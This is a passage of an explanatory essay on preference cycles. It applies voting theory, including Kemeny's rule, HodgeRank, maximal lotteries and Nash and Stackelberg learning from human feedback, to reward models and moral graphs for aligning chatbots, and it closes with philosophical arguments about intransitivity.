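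Condorcet had already attacked Borda over this kind of result. In his example, 81 people rank Peter, Paul and Jack. Peter beats Paul by 41 to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, so there is no cycle. Borda's count still puts Paul first, because Paul beats Jack by a wider margin, 69 to 12. Condorcet objected to using votes about Jack to decide between Peter and Paul. A supporter of Borda can answer that a one-vote lead is weak evidence, and that results against Jack are evidence too.

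### Reading the circular part

Jiang and colleagues think a ranking alone is incomplete, and they offer the circular part as a "certificate of reliability". When it is small, the scores account for most of what people said, but when it is large, no set of scores describes the votes well and the resulting order means little. In the example, the circular part makes up 88% of the sum of squared margins.

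The remainder also divides into local and global inconsistency. Local inconsistency occurs among three values that have all been compared with each other, while global inconsistency appears only around longer loops. A cycle of four values is global if neither diagonal pair has been compared, because it contains no triangle to check. Jiang and colleagues illustrate local inconsistency with diners who can't agree on how to rank hamburgers, hot dogs and pizzas, or caviar, foie gras and truffles, but nearly all prefer the second group to the first. The ranking between the groups is reliable even though the rankings within them are not.

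The size of the circular part alone, however, doesn't show whether the margins form a cycle. If all 100 people ranked A above B above C, every margin would be 100. Scores can't reproduce these margins, because leads of 100 for A over B and for B over C would imply a lead of 200 for A over C. The best fit leaves a circular part of 33.3 on each edge, the same as in the example with a cycle, even though these people agree about everything. Only the share distinguishes the two cases, since it is 11% here and 88% in the example with a cycle.

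Even the circular share depends on which values are in the graph. Adding D to the example lowers the share from 88% to 10%, though nobody has changed their mind about A, B or C, because the three unanimous margins over D outweigh the others. A designer could make almost any graph look consistent by adding some values that everyone rejects.

"Statistical Ranking and Combinatorial Hodge Theory", which introduced HodgeRank, warns that circular inconsistencies may be inherent in the data rather than caused by noise, so it doesn't hold the strict form of the error view. HodgeRank measures the inconsistency without determining its cause.

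### Bradley–Terry scores and reward models

Companies that train chatbots use similar scores on a large scale. People compare pairs of answers, and developers use these comparisons to train a reward model, a program that predicts how good people would find an answer. The chatbot then learns to produce answers with high predicted scores. The usual formula is the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers A to B is 1/(1 + e^−(a − b)), where a and b are the two scores. Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of one point gives about 73%.

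Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, survey what this procedure does when people disagree. If every answer can have its own score and data are unlimited, the Bradley–Terry model ranks answers exactly as Borda's count does, because the fit makes each answer's predicted average win rate equal to its actual one, which is its Borda score. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, observe that this happens even when designers mean to stay neutral about how to combine opinions.

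Suppose A, B and C are three answers and, as in the example, 65% of voters prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C and 60% prefer C to A. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores predict 48%, 58% and 43%, each about 17 points too low. The scores put B narrowly ahead of A, and neither the chatbot nor someone who sees only the three scores can tell that there was a cycle. Halpern and colleagues point out that strong training can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in behaviour.

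Some developers record only which answer won each majority vote, not the size of the majority. Halpern and colleagues explain that the reward model then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks options by how many others they beat. In the example, A, B and C each beat two others, so they tie.

Near-duplicates can also change which value comes first. If someone adds a close copy of B, and the 100 people split evenly between B and the copy, A gets 65 + 65 + 40 = 170 points against the other two values and the copy, while B gets 35 + 75 + 50 = 160 and drops from first place. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to answers in crowded regions, though someone has to decide what counts as close. Kemeny's rule is also affected by copies. A copy of C doubles the penalty for contradicting C over A from 20 to 40. Contradicting A over B then carries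 the smaller penalty, so B replaces A at the top. Ranked pairs keeps A first in both cases. This matters for moral graphs because the process that merges duplicate cards can miss some.

A real reward model can't set each answer's score independently, because it calculates all the scores from shared parameters. Ge and colleagues, whose result the survey reports, showed that it can therefore rank two answers in the wrong order even when everyone agrees which is better. Training looks for the parameters that best fit all the comparisons overall, which may mean getting the unanimous pair wrong to fit others that carry more weight. In the example, this would be like ranking D above A.

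The same score can also reflect different kinds of disagreement. If each person makes one comparison, the results look the same whether everyone is indifferent between two answers or half the population strongly prefers each one. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to tell these cases apart, under some conditions on how preferences vary.

### Finding the best order of 85 values

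Kemeny's rule arguably fits the error view best, but it is hard to compute. Eighty-five values can be ordered in about 3 × 10^128 ways. Finding the best order is NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. *Electing the Most Probable Without Eliminating the Irrational* notes that finding only the winner is just as hard.

In practice, 85 values are manageable. *Efficient space reduction techniques by optimized majority rules for the Kemeny aggregation* (Phung and Hamel, 2025) solves such problems exactly by settling most pairs before the main search. If every value in one block beats every value in another, all the best orders put the first block ahead, so each block can be sorted separately. In the example, A, B and C form one block and D forms another. A related test takes one pair at a time and fixes its order if no set of values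 placed between the two could outweigh the pair's margin.

They tested this on real sets of rankings with 81 to 120 options. Even for the 51 sets that came closest to random voting, the whole calculation averaged under a second on a laptop. A commercial solver that used only the basic block division took about ten seconds. These voters ranked every option, unlike participants in the moral graph, but a graph with a single cycle is far easier because it only requires finding the weakest edge in that cycle.

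Pairs of values that nobody compared cause a different problem. An order incurs no penalty for how it ranks them, so a sparse graph usually has a huge number of equally good orders. The calculation returns one of these, and someone who reads it from top to bottom may mistake arbitrary placements for judgements.

*Robust large-scale approximate solutions of the constrained Kemeny aggregation ranking problem* (Phung and Hamel, 2026) collects and extends guarantees for quick approximations of the best order. One method based on the positions of options in people's rankings never contradicts more than twice as many votes as the best order, and Copeland's rule never contradicts more than four times as many. These guarantees are too loose to settle a close cycle. In the example, the best order contradicts 120 votes, so the first guarantee allows up to 240. The order A, B, D, C contradicts 220,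 which is within that limit, although it ranks D above C and everyone thinks C is wiser. The methods often do much better than their guarantees, but there is little reason to use them for a graph of 85 values.

### Votes that share a mistake

Maximum likelihood assumes that people err independently, in which case errors tend to cancel as more people vote. If people make the same mistake for the same reason, extra votes only make the mistake look more certain.

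Votes in a moral graph may not be independent, because participants judge stories written by a language model. If everyone who compares discipline with curiosity reads the same persuasive story about astronomy, a flaw in the story affects all of them. Fifty votes on one story may then be little better evidence than a few independent votes. A defender could ask for several stories about each pair, written from different angles, so that the flaws in one don't decide the result. This would bring the votes closer to independence, though stories from one model may still share a slant.

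The usual calculation also assumes that everyone is equally accurate. When they aren't, Young says each person's vote should have a weight of log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the person is right. In his example of a five-member central bank board, two members have been right 90% of the time and three 60% of the time, so each of the first two should get about 5.4 times as much weight as each of the others.

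Weighting people by how often they are right can change the winner. Suppose the smallest group, the 25 people who rank C, A, B, are right 75% of the time and the other 75 people are right 60% of the time. Each of the 25 then counts as much as 2.7 of the others, so together they count for about 68 votes. The cycle remains, but B over C is now its weakest edge, with 75 votes against 68. Removing that edge gives the order C, A, B, so C wins, whereas A won with equal weights and B won with Borda's count.

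For central bankers the weights can come from a track record, since inflation figures can eventually be used to check who was right, but judgements about wisdom have no such record. A defender can say that equal weights are the fairest assumption when nobody knows who judges better. That is a good answer for a public process, but it doesn't make the resulting order more likely to be true.

A more basic problem is that maximum likelihood returns the best-fitting order even when that order fits the votes badly. If the true order were A, B, C and people erred at random, more of them should reverse one neighbouring pair than make the two swaps needed to reach B, C, A or C, A, B. In the example, nobody is one swap away and 60 people are two swaps away. Under Mallows's model, the chance that all 60 would be two swaps away rather than one is less than one in a billion billion. Three groups with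 different orders explain these votes far better than one true order and random error, and a mixture model, which allows for several groups, would detect them. The example is artificial, and real votes may fit the error view much better, but anyone who wants to remove a cycle as noise should check the fit first.

### Overruling a majority

Ranking A above B and B above C contradicts the 60 people who judged C wiser than A. Deleting the edge for their judgement from a moral graph places C below A rather than leaving the pair undecided, because support still passes from C to B and from B to A. Only 40 of the 100 people accept both steps in that chain.

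Defenders reply that every choice here overrules a majority. If a chatbot acts on A, 60 people think C would have been wiser. If it acts on B, 65 think A would have been wiser, and if it acts on C, 75 think B would have been. The chatbot has to act on one of them, and A overrules the smallest majority. The error view supports a stronger reply, which is that the votes on the other two pairs are also evidence about A and C. When that evidence outweighs a 60 to 40 vote, the most likely explanation is that the 60 were wrong.

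Young adds that Kemeny's rule limits how much other options can affect a ranking. Arrow's theorem means that the order of two options must sometimes depend on a third, but under Kemeny's rule the order within any consecutive stretch of the final list stays the same when all the options outside it are removed. In his example with 100 voters, three serious options and three inferior ones, Borda's count orders the serious options b, a, c on their own and c, a, b when the inferior ones are included. Kemeny's rule orders them a, b, c both times. He also shows that Kemeny's rule is the only one that has this property and four standard ones, which are treating voters alike, treating options alike, respecting unanimity, and keeping an order that two separate groups have each reached when their votes are combined.

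The protection covers only consecutive stretches of the order, and A and C are at opposite ends with B between them. If B weren't in the graph, C would be above A by 60 votes to 40. So A's place above C depends on whether somebody happened to contribute B, which is uncomfortable if the order is meant to record which of the two is wiser.

Young's last reply does not assume a true order. Kemeny's ranking is the median of everyone's rankings, so it also works as a compromise between people with different values. Young prefers the median to the mean, which minimises squared distances and so gives extra weight to the people furthest from everyone else. In his example, 21 of 41 voters rank a, b, c, and the median is that same ranking, while the mean puts b first. This makes Kemeny's rule attractive to people who doubt that there is any truth about wisdom to find. But anyone who defends the rule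 this way can no longer call the cycle an error. If A, B, C is a compromise, the 60 people who put C above A made no mistake, and the ranking leaves out a real disagreement so that the chatbot can give an answer.

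## The view that cycles are real conflicts and should be kept

If the 60 people who put C above A made no mistake, the cycle accurately describes a real disagreement and needs no correction. Every ordering of A, B and C contradicts a majority of at least 60 people on some pair, so a designer who publishes one is choosing which majority to overrule. That choice is political, and someone who sees only the ranking can't tell that the designer made it.

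Halpern and colleagues make a similar complaint about reward models. Standard training treats the people who compare answers as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared judgement. If they really disagree, fitting one score to each answer settles the trade-offs between their values without showing how. When the majorities form a cycle, any method that must return a single answer has to break it somewhere.

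People who want to keep the cycle still have to tell a chatbot what to do, and they disagree about how.

### Questions with winners and losers

Klingefjord and colleagues hold a limited version of this view. They think most conflicts between values are only apparent and arise because someone has offered a slogan instead of a value or is thinking of a different situation. Many of the remaining conflicts disappear when someone finds a third value that both sides accept as wiser. In about 4% of cases none of this resolved the conflict, so they recommended neither value and left the choice to the model's discretion.

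They also expect some questions to have no such third value, because they are about power and one side gains what the other loses. They expect these questions to produce cycles, which they say their process can't resolve. They suggest splitting the chatbot into separate personalised models, or settling the matter another way, such as by a vote.

It is easy to see how a fight over power could produce a cycle. Suppose three districts have to divide $90 million by majority vote, and each cares only about its own share:

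| Plan | District 1 | District 2 | District 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60 | 30 | 0 |
| Y | 0 | 60 | 30 |
| Z | 30 | 0 | 60 |

Districts 2 and 3 prefer Y to X, districts 1 and 3 prefer Z to Y, and districts 1 and 2 prefer X to Z. More discussion wouldn't uncover a mistake, since each district is right about its own interest. Even an equal split loses to a plan that gives two of the districts 45 each.

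A conflict produces a cycle only if it has at least three parties. If 60 people want one thing and 40 want the opposite, a majority vote produces an ordinary edge, and the graph records the winning side's value as "wiser". So a cycle may be a sign of a power struggle, but the absence of cycles doesn't rule one out.

Voting doesn't help much either, because pairwise votes produced the cycle. If the 100 people each name a favourite, A wins with 40 votes. If they vote on two values and then put the winner against the third, the third always wins, because A beats B but loses to C, B beats C but loses to A, and C beats A but loses to B. A group can still accept the result as legitimate if it agreed on the procedure beforehand, but the result isn't evidence that the winner is the wisest value.

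### Removing the edges or merging the values

The simplest way to avoid choosing among A, B and C is to drop all three edges between them, as Klingefjord and colleagues did with the one cycle they found. A, B and C then all rank above D but not against each other, as they would under a near-unanimous threshold.

This correctly shows that A, B and C have no order, but it discards the reason. In the new graph they look the same as three values that no one ever compared, and the graph no longer records the 75 to 25 vote for B over C.

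Merging the values keeps more. The top set is the smallest group of values that each beat every value outside the group. In the example it is A, B and C. A can't be the whole set because C beats it, and adding C means adding B, which beats C. The set needs no more values because all three beat D. If a designer replaces the three with a single node labelled "A, B or C", the graph has two nodes and one arrow, from D to the merged node.

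The same method works on any graph. The designer merges two values into one node whenever each can reach the other by following the arrows. The resulting graph never has a cycle, because if some merged nodes formed one, their members could all reach each other and would already share a node. The designer can keep the original edges inside each node so that an auditor can see who disagreed with whom.

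In a sparse graph, merging works better than looking for the top set. Suppose nobody had compared A with D. Then A wouldn't beat D, so the top set would grow from A, B and C to all four values. Merging would still give the same two nodes, because D has arrows to B and C. Fewer than 3% of the published graph's pairs were compared, so its top set would contain nearly every value.

Large merged nodes are the main weakness of this approach. Suppose people compare every pair of 85 values. Of the 3,570 judgements, 3,569 agree with a single order from least to most wise, but the other one puts the bottom value above the top one. That one edge makes every value reachable from every other, so all 85 end up in one node (and in the top set) and the graph no longer ranks any value above another. One could require strong evidence for an edge before letting it merge nodes, but that means deciding which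 edges to believe, as the error view does.

A top set can even include a value that everyone thinks is worse than another. Suppose all 100 people move D to just below C in their rankings. The ranking of the 40 stays the same, while the 35 now rank the values B, C, D, A and the 25 rank them C, D, A, B. D now beats A by 60 to 40, so it joins the top set, even though all 100 people judge C wiser than D.

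### What PageRank does with a cycle

Klingefjord and colleagues picked the winning values for each context with PageRank, which scores values using a random walk through the graph. At each step, the walk usually follows a random arrow out of the current value, but sometimes it jumps to a random value anywhere in the graph. A value's score is the share of time the walk spends on it in the long run. Since arrows point to wiser values, a value scores well if many others lead to it, and better still if those others have high scores.

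For the 100 people, suppose the wanderer follows an arrow 85% of the time, which is the usual setting, and jumps the other 15%. The calculation goes like this:

1. Start every value at 25%.
2. Give each value its share of the jumps, which is 15% divided by four, or 3.75%.
3. Add 85% of whatever arrives along the arrows. A, B and C each receive all of one neighbour's score and a third of D's, and D receives nothing.
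4. Repeat until the scores stop changing.

After one round, A, B and C each have 32.1% and D has 3.75%, and further rounds change nothing. The three values tie because the arrows are arranged the same way around each. This version is unweighted, so the margins of 30, 50 and 20 don't affect the result.

The jumps guarantee that the scores converge even when the graph has cycles. This is useful for ranking web pages, where cycles of links are common and not a problem. In a moral graph, it means that the scores alone don't reveal a cycle. A three-way tie might make a careful reader suspicious, but a small change can break it. If people compare a fifth value, E, only with A and judge E less wise, the scores become 32.3% for A, 31.3% for C and 30.4% for B, so A ranks first.

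More strangely, PageRank ranks C second and B third, although 75 of the 100 people think B is wiser than C. This happens because A passes its extra support to C, which then passes it on to B. The order A, C, B contradicts 170 of the 300 votes on these values, and only one of the six possible orders contradicts more.

Weighting the arrows helps a little. If each value passes its score to the others in proportion to the votes they received against it, A gets 33.6%, B 32.2% and C 30.4% in the original example. This order is at least sensible, but it still doesn't show that A loses to C.

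One reason Klingefjord and colleagues prefer PageRank to counting votes is that they think chaining lets expertise surface. Their evidence comes from 60 conversations in which participants said they had had or considered an abortion. The value that came up most often in those conversations, "Informed Autonomy", rose to the top of the PageRank list as more participants' answers came in, while its position by direct votes slipped slightly. The evidence is thin because it covers one value in one scenario, but it does show what a designer would give up by counting only direct votes. A designer could keep PageRank and first run a separate search for cycles, which takes a computer almost no time.

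### Choosing by lottery

Each of these methods either gives a chatbot no way to choose among A, B and C or makes the choice implicitly. A maximal lottery chooses explicitly, at random. The designer assigns each value a probability so that no single value, and no other lottery, would beat this lottery on average in majority comparisons. Germain Kreweras proposed the idea in 1965, and Peter Fishburn developed it in 1984.

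Let a, b and c be the probabilities of A, B and C. D gets none, since it loses to all three. Compared with always choosing A, the lottery loses by 30 when it draws B and wins by 20 when it draws C, so it at least ties on average only if 20c is at least 30b. Similarly, 30a must be at least 50c for the lottery to at least tie with B, and 50b must be at least 20a for it to at least tie with C. The first and third conditions together make c at least 0.6a, and the second makes it at most 0.6a. So c is 0.6a and b is 0.4a. Since the three probabilities add up to 1, A gets 50%, B gets 20% and C gets 30%.

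Multiplying each margin by the probability of the draw confirms that nothing beats this lottery:

| Opponent | When it draws A | When it draws B | When it draws C | Average margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −6 | +6 | 0 |
| B | +15 | 0 | −15 | 0 |
| C | −10 | +10 | 0 | 0 |
| D | +50 | +20 | +30 | +100 |

If one value beat all the others, the lottery would choose it every time, so the choice is random only when majorities leave no winner. The lottery never draws from outside the top set, and it can exclude values within that set. In the version where everyone ranks D just below C, D is in the top set but the lottery gives it zero probability.

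In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) argue that language models should learn to answer according to a maximal lottery. A model already samples its answers from a probability distribution, so a lottery is a natural training target. They point out that when preferences form a cycle, the narrow lead that ordinary reward training gives one answer may be an accident. They also cite Brandl and Brandt's proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic rule that satisfies versions of Arrow's conditions adapted to probabilistic choice.

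If someone adds an exact copy of B, the two copies share B's 20% and A and C keep their shares, whereas a duplicate of B changed the winner under Borda's count. Halpern and colleagues warn that near-copies can still change the lottery, however close they are. The result between A and B also still depends on C, since without C, A beats B outright and gets 100%.

The probabilities are hard to explain to the people who voted, because each value's chance depends on the margin between the other two. Suppose five of the 35 people who rank B, C, A change their ranking to A, B, C, moving A from last to first and C from second place to last. A's chance stays at 50%, B's drops to 10%, and C's rises from 30% to 40%. The arithmetic is right, because A now beats B by a larger margin and the lottery offsets this by giving more weight to C, which beats A. But those five people might reasonably ask why ranking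 C lower made the chatbot more likely to use it.

Drawing a person at random and following that person's ranking would be easier to explain. It gives A 40%, B 35% and C 25%. Allan Gibbard showed in 1977 that only this sort of method both gives nobody a reason to lie about their ranking and never picks a value that everyone ranks below another. However, a majority would on average prefer using A, by a margin of 5.5. Using a lottery therefore still involves a political choice about whether the odds should reflect how many people favour each value or how the values fare against each other, though it does make those odds public.

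### Training a model against itself

A question about abortion has too many possible answers for anyone to list them all and work out a lottery by hand. Nash learning from human feedback, which Munos and colleagues introduced, approximates one through training. Two copies of a language model answer the same prompt, and a separate model, trained on human comparisons, predicts how likely a random person is to prefer each answer. The language model is then trained to give the answers that tend to win more often. As it shifts towards A, answers like C start winning more often, which pulls it back. The goal is an equilibrium, where no other way of answering would beat the model's more than half the time.

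Maura-Rivero and colleagues prove that this equilibrium is a maximal lottery. The game uses win rates where the lottery uses margins, but a win rate is half the margin plus one half. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) likewise explains that the two solutions coincide because one payoff table is a rescaled version of the other. For the 100 people, a model trained this way would use A half the time, B a fifth of the time and C the rest. Halpern and colleagues add that the match is exact only for a fixed prompt with a limited set of answers and no penalty for drifting from the original model. Developers normally apply such a penalty, so the trained model's probability of giving each answer also depends on the original model's.

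One argument for Nash learning doesn't rely on cycles. Suppose each person gets some amount of benefit from each answer, and the comparisons show only which answer they prefer. Halpern and colleagues report a result by Gölz and colleagues on how much total benefit a method can lose in the worst case. The loss grows with η, which measures how reliably people choose the answer that benefits them more. When η is large, the best possible answer can give about η/2 times as much total benefit as a maximal lottery, and no method given one anonymous comparison per person can guarantee a smaller ratio. For ordinary reward training, the ratio can reach at least η.

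Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause (2025), in *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback*, object that random answers are undesirable where people need consistency. They have the two players take turns. A Leader answers first, then a Follower sees that answer and tries to give one that people would prefer. The Leader learns to give the answer that the Follower can improve on least.

In the example, if the Leader plays A, the Follower replies with C, and 40% of people still prefer A. If the Leader plays B, the reply is A, and 35% still prefer B. If the Leader plays C, the reply is B, and 25% still prefer C. So the Leader always plays A. Kemeny's rule and ranked pairs also chose A, by cutting the cycle at its weakest edge. The Leader's choice doesn't require treating that edge as a mistake, but a user who reads only the first answer gets the same advice as under the error view.

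The Follower keeps the conflict visible by giving C to a user who rejects A, and B to one who rejects C, so three answers cover the whole cycle. For a user picked at random from the 100 people, the chance of seeing their favourite within two answers is 65%, compared with 55% for two draws from the maximal lottery. Within three answers it is 100%, compared with 69% for three draws.

Pásztor and colleagues tested the method on a small language model with 500 million parameters, using a preference model built from HelpSteer2. That dataset contains 11,826 dialogues that people rated on five qualities, such as correctness and verbosity. They trained other copies of the language model with Nash learning and with ordinary reward training, then used the same preference model to judge the results. The Leader and the Nash model were evenly matched, and each beat the reward-trained model about 61% of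 the time. The Follower's revised answers beat the Nash model's 59% of the time and the Leader's first answers 60.5% of the time.

The Follower had the advantage of a second attempt, but that alone doesn't explain the result. When the reward-trained model tried to improve its own answers, the preference model rated the new version higher only 40% of the time. The test can't separate learning to handle cycles from learning to revise well, which would help even if everyone agreed. In a larger test, using models with 8 billion parameters, the Follower scored higher than the Leader on a benchmark of which answers people prefer (44.6% against 35.0%, after a correction for length), but lower on one that checks whether answers follow precise instructions (61.9% against 71.7%).

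Pásztor and colleagues also show how a gap in the data can hide a conflict. Suppose the full set of preferences is A over B, B over C and C over A. If nobody compares C with A, a reward model trained on the other two comparisons ranks A first. If the missing comparison is between A and B, B ranks first, and if it is between B and C, C ranks first. None of these datasets contains a cycle. In a moral graph, where most pairs have no edge, a missing comparison could decide a political question in the same way without anyone noticing.

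### Modelling the ranking and the cycle separately

HodgeRank splits votes into a part that scores can explain and a circular part. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar split into the model that predicts people's preferences. Each answer gets an ordinary score and a position, rather like a place on a clock face. On position alone, an answer beats any other that lies less than half a turn clockwise from it. If A is at 12 o'clock, B at 4 and C at 8, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The model adds the score and position parts to predict the vote.

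An earlier design, the General Preference Model, used only positions, so it has trouble when one answer beats everything in a cycle. On a single clock face, that answer could beat the answers at 12, 4 and 8 o'clock only if all three lay within the same half turn, and they don't. More dimensions help, but Huang and colleagues prove that no fixed number of them is enough for every cycle. A model with a separate score can rate the dominant answer far above the rest. In the 100-person example, a low score would put D at the bottom while the positions of A, B and C preserve their cycle.

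The test used artificial data with three answers in a cycle and a fourth that beats all three. The new model identified the dominant answer sooner than the earlier design and ended up more accurate. The earlier design with a single clock face never learned the cycle. This is good evidence that the new model can represent a cycle if there is one.

The results on real preference data are less clear. The design scored slightly higher than the best alternatives on RewardBench 2, which tests whether a model can pick out the best of several answers. It scored 57.6% against 56.4% with a small base model, and 70.95% against 70.1% with a larger one. With the larger model, in the version with more dimensions, removing one of the design's constraints raised the score by 0.58 points, so the larger model's 0.85-point gain might have little to do with cycles. The test also covers maths and factual accuracy,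 where a better score is weak evidence about people's values. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the positions may have picked up some of the ordinary ranking, since they didn't average out to zero as the theory requires.

They then used the model to train chatbots by a form of self-play. In the first round the ranking part counted double and the cyclic part didn't count, and the two weights gradually approached each other in later rounds. With the smaller preference model, a chatbot trained this way won 46.8% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts on which GPT-4 Turbo judges the answers, compared with 40.9% for training with ordinary scores and 42.1% for training with the earlier design. But in the third round, which produced these figures, the ranking part still counted nearly four times as much as the cyclic part. On another benchmark, this schedule scored 1.75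 points higher than a version that gave both parts full weight throughout, so part of the improvement came from giving the cyclic part less weight.

### Different advice for the same question

Suppose two girls in the same situation ask a chatbot the same question about abortion. Under the maximal lottery, one may get advice based on A and the other advice based on C, purely by chance. Most people expect an adviser to treat similar cases the same way. If the second girl found out, she would not accept a random draw as a reason for the difference.

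A defender of the lottery can say that it treated the girls alike, because both faced the same odds, and that a fixed rule would give them both advice that at least 60% of people think is worse than some alternative. Equal odds work for sharing out something scarce, like a place at a school, but advice isn't scarce, and the chatbot can give both girls the same advice. The objection to a fixed rule also applies to the lottery. Once the lottery has drawn a value, the majority that prefers another one averages 65.5 people, which is more than the 60 who would object if the chatbot always used A.

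The designer could draw once and use the result for everybody, which would make the advice consistent but let a single draw decide what everyone is told. It would be better for the chatbot to skip the draw and tell each girl that thoughtful people take three different views of what matters here, explaining A, B and C and leaving out D. Halpern and colleagues list this among the ways to use several models at once. It suits conversations, where there is room to explain, but not systems that have to act, such as one that approves or refuses requests. Even in a conversation, someone in distress may need one clear piece of help more than a survey of opinion.

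### A model for each group

With separate models, the group of 40 would get a chatbot that follows A, the group of 35 would get one that follows B, and the group of 25 would get one that follows C. Everyone would get their first choice, and none of the three models would contain a cycle, because each group's ranking is consistent. Halpern and colleagues describe several ways to build such models. Developers can sort people by demographics or by how they vote, then train a reward model for each cluster. They can also skip the sorting and fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices reproduce the overall votes, or estimate each user's tastes from a handful of comparisons.

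But this gives up the common target that the moral graph was supposed to provide. Klingefjord and colleagues wanted values that people across the political spectrum could recognise as wise, and they warn against a world of AI systems that just do what they are told instead of looking for solutions in which everyone gains. Personalised models bring that world somewhat closer. Halpern and colleagues also report concerns that such models could narrow what people hear and reinforce what they already believe. A girl whose views put her in the group of 40 might never learn that most people judge C wiser than A.

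Personalised models are also a poor fit for the questions for which Klingefjord and colleagues propose them. They make most sense when the advice mainly affects the person who asked for it. Each of the three districts could have a chatbot that argues for that district's plan, but this would not settle how to divide the $90 million. When one side's gain is another's loss, someone eventually has to make a decision that binds everyone.

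The three models don't have to differ on everything, however. All 100 people agree about D, so all three models can share that judgement. In a larger graph, they could share every edge outside the merged nodes and differ only where the majorities form a cycle. A designer could also have each model mention the other groups' values when it gives advice, so that people get an answer they can accept and still know that others disagree.

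## The view that a cycle comes from shifting criteria

A separate model for each group removes the cycle only if everyone in the group ranks the values consistently. Some philosophers think even a careful person can rank them in a cycle, because the considerations relevant to comparing two values may depend on which two she is comparing. She could then judge A wiser than B, B wiser than C and C wiser than A, and be right each time.

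If so, nobody made a mistake, and people need not disagree for the cycle to arise. They answered three different questions that all used the word "wiser". Cutting the weakest edge would discard a correct judgement, and a lottery would leave to chance something that people might settle by answering better questions.

Klingefjord and colleagues' account of moral learning allows cycles to arise from shifting criteria. They describe a gain in wisdom as a "locally-justified transition" from one set of values to another, with no universal rule behind it. If each step is justified only locally, the steps are not guaranteed to form a consistent order.

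### One person with three criteria

The 100 people's rankings could equally describe a single adviser who judges values by three criteria. Suppose she gives 40% of the weight to how much freedom a value leaves the person in distress, 35% to how well it draws on people who know them, and 25% to how quickly it calms them. She ranks the values A, B, C, D on freedom; B, C, A, D on drawing on other people; and C, A, B, D on calm.

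She compares two values at a time and picks the one that is ahead on criteria with more than half the weight. For example, she picks A over B because A is ahead on freedom and calm, which together carry 65% of the weight. The weights match the sizes of the three groups, so her judgements form the same cycle as the majorities among the 100 people.

She wasn't careless, since she used the same criteria and the same weights every time. What she left out is how far ahead each value was. Set D aside and suppose that on each criterion the best value scores 1, the middle one 0.5 and the worst 0:

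| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom | 0.40 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Other people | 0.35 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Calm | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Weighted total | | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.425 |

The totals give the order B, A, C. Adding up scores can never produce a cycle, because each value ends up with a single number.

A critic will therefore tell her to add up each option's scores across the criteria. She can reply that she doesn't have the numbers, because she can see that A leaves more freedom than B but may not know whether that difference is larger or smaller than the difference in how much they draw on other people. If her criteria give only rankings, Arrow's theorem applies to them just as it does to voters, with a criterion as the dictator. She could always follow freedom, for example, but then the other two criteria would never matter.

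In this example the criteria stay the same from pair to pair. The philosopher Larry Temkin makes a stronger claim, that a consideration can matter in one comparison and be irrelevant in another. His paper *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (1987) bases this claim on Derek Parfit's puzzle about populations. Suppose a small world contains 100 people whose lives all score 100 for well-being. An extended world contains the same 100 people, just as well off, and another 100 whose lives score 60 but are still well worth living. A level world contains 200 people whose lives all score 85.

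The extended world seems no worse than the small one, because the extra people have good lives and harm nobody. The level world seems better than the extended one, because it has more equality and a higher total (17,000 against 16,000). Yet many people think the small world is better than the level one, where nobody is as well off. According to Temkin, inequality counts against the extended world when the alternative is the level world, because the worse-off people could have had more, but not when the alternative is the small world, where those people would not exist. If so, how good the extended world is depends partly on what it is compared with, and there is no reason to expect "better than" to be transitive.

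### From torture to a hangnail

A better-known argument concerns pain. Theron Pummer traces it to an example by Stuart Rachels, which Temkin used in a 1996 paper. Rachels (1998) gave his own version in a thesis.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2017) sets out the argument as a series of 26 experiences. The first is a year of the worst torture you can imagine. Each later experience lasts twice as long as the one before and hurts slightly less, until the last is 2^25 years (about 34 million) of something like a hangnail. Each experience seems worse than the one before it, since almost anyone would choose a year of agony over two years of nearly the same agony. If "worse than" is transitive, the hangnail is worse than the torture, which Temkin finds incredible. *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox* quotes a passage where he holds that a hangnail would be preferable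 to two years of torture however long one lived. With that judgement added, the 26 experiences form a cycle.

We appear to shift criteria between comparisons. Neighbouring pains are almost equally intense, so we judge them by duration, but we judge the two ends of the sequence by intensity.

*Heuristics and biases in a purported counterexample* accepts that people's criteria shift in this way, but argues that they shift for a bad reason and that we should therefore distrust the small steps. People often use a shortcut called similarity-based decision-making, in which they ignore a dimension on which two options are nearly the same. At each step they ignore only a slight difference in intensity, but 25 slight differences add up to the whole difference between torture and a hangnail.

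This explanation is worrying for moral graphs because participants mostly compare similar values, which the software pairs together. They may accept a series of small losses that they would reject if they saw the first and last values side by side. If nobody compares those two, no cycle appears, and support passes along the whole chain.

Another reply is that "better than" is transitive but not every step in the series is a real case of it. Hájek and Rabinowicz suggest that some options are only "almost better" than their neighbours, a relation that isn't transitive and allows cycles. Roughly, several ways of ranking the options can be reasonable at once, and one option is almost better than another if nearly all of them put it first. They compare the puzzle to Condorcet's paradox. It is persuasive because, by the earlier arithmetic, every edge in a cycle of 26 options can have the support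 of 25/26 of the rankings, or 96%, so someone who checks one step at a time will find little to object to.

*The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* challenges the argument more directly, by building similar series from mixtures of good and bad experiences. Anyone who accepts the reasoning about pain must then say that something good is worse than something that isn't good, or give up the idea of good altogether. The paper concludes that the original argument must be faulty too. This seems stronger than objecting that cycles are odd, since Temkin and Rachels already accept that they are.

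Temkin doesn't claim to have settled the matter. A review of his later book, *Rethinking the Good*, describes it as exploratory and says it offers no answers to the problems it raises.

### Broome's reply

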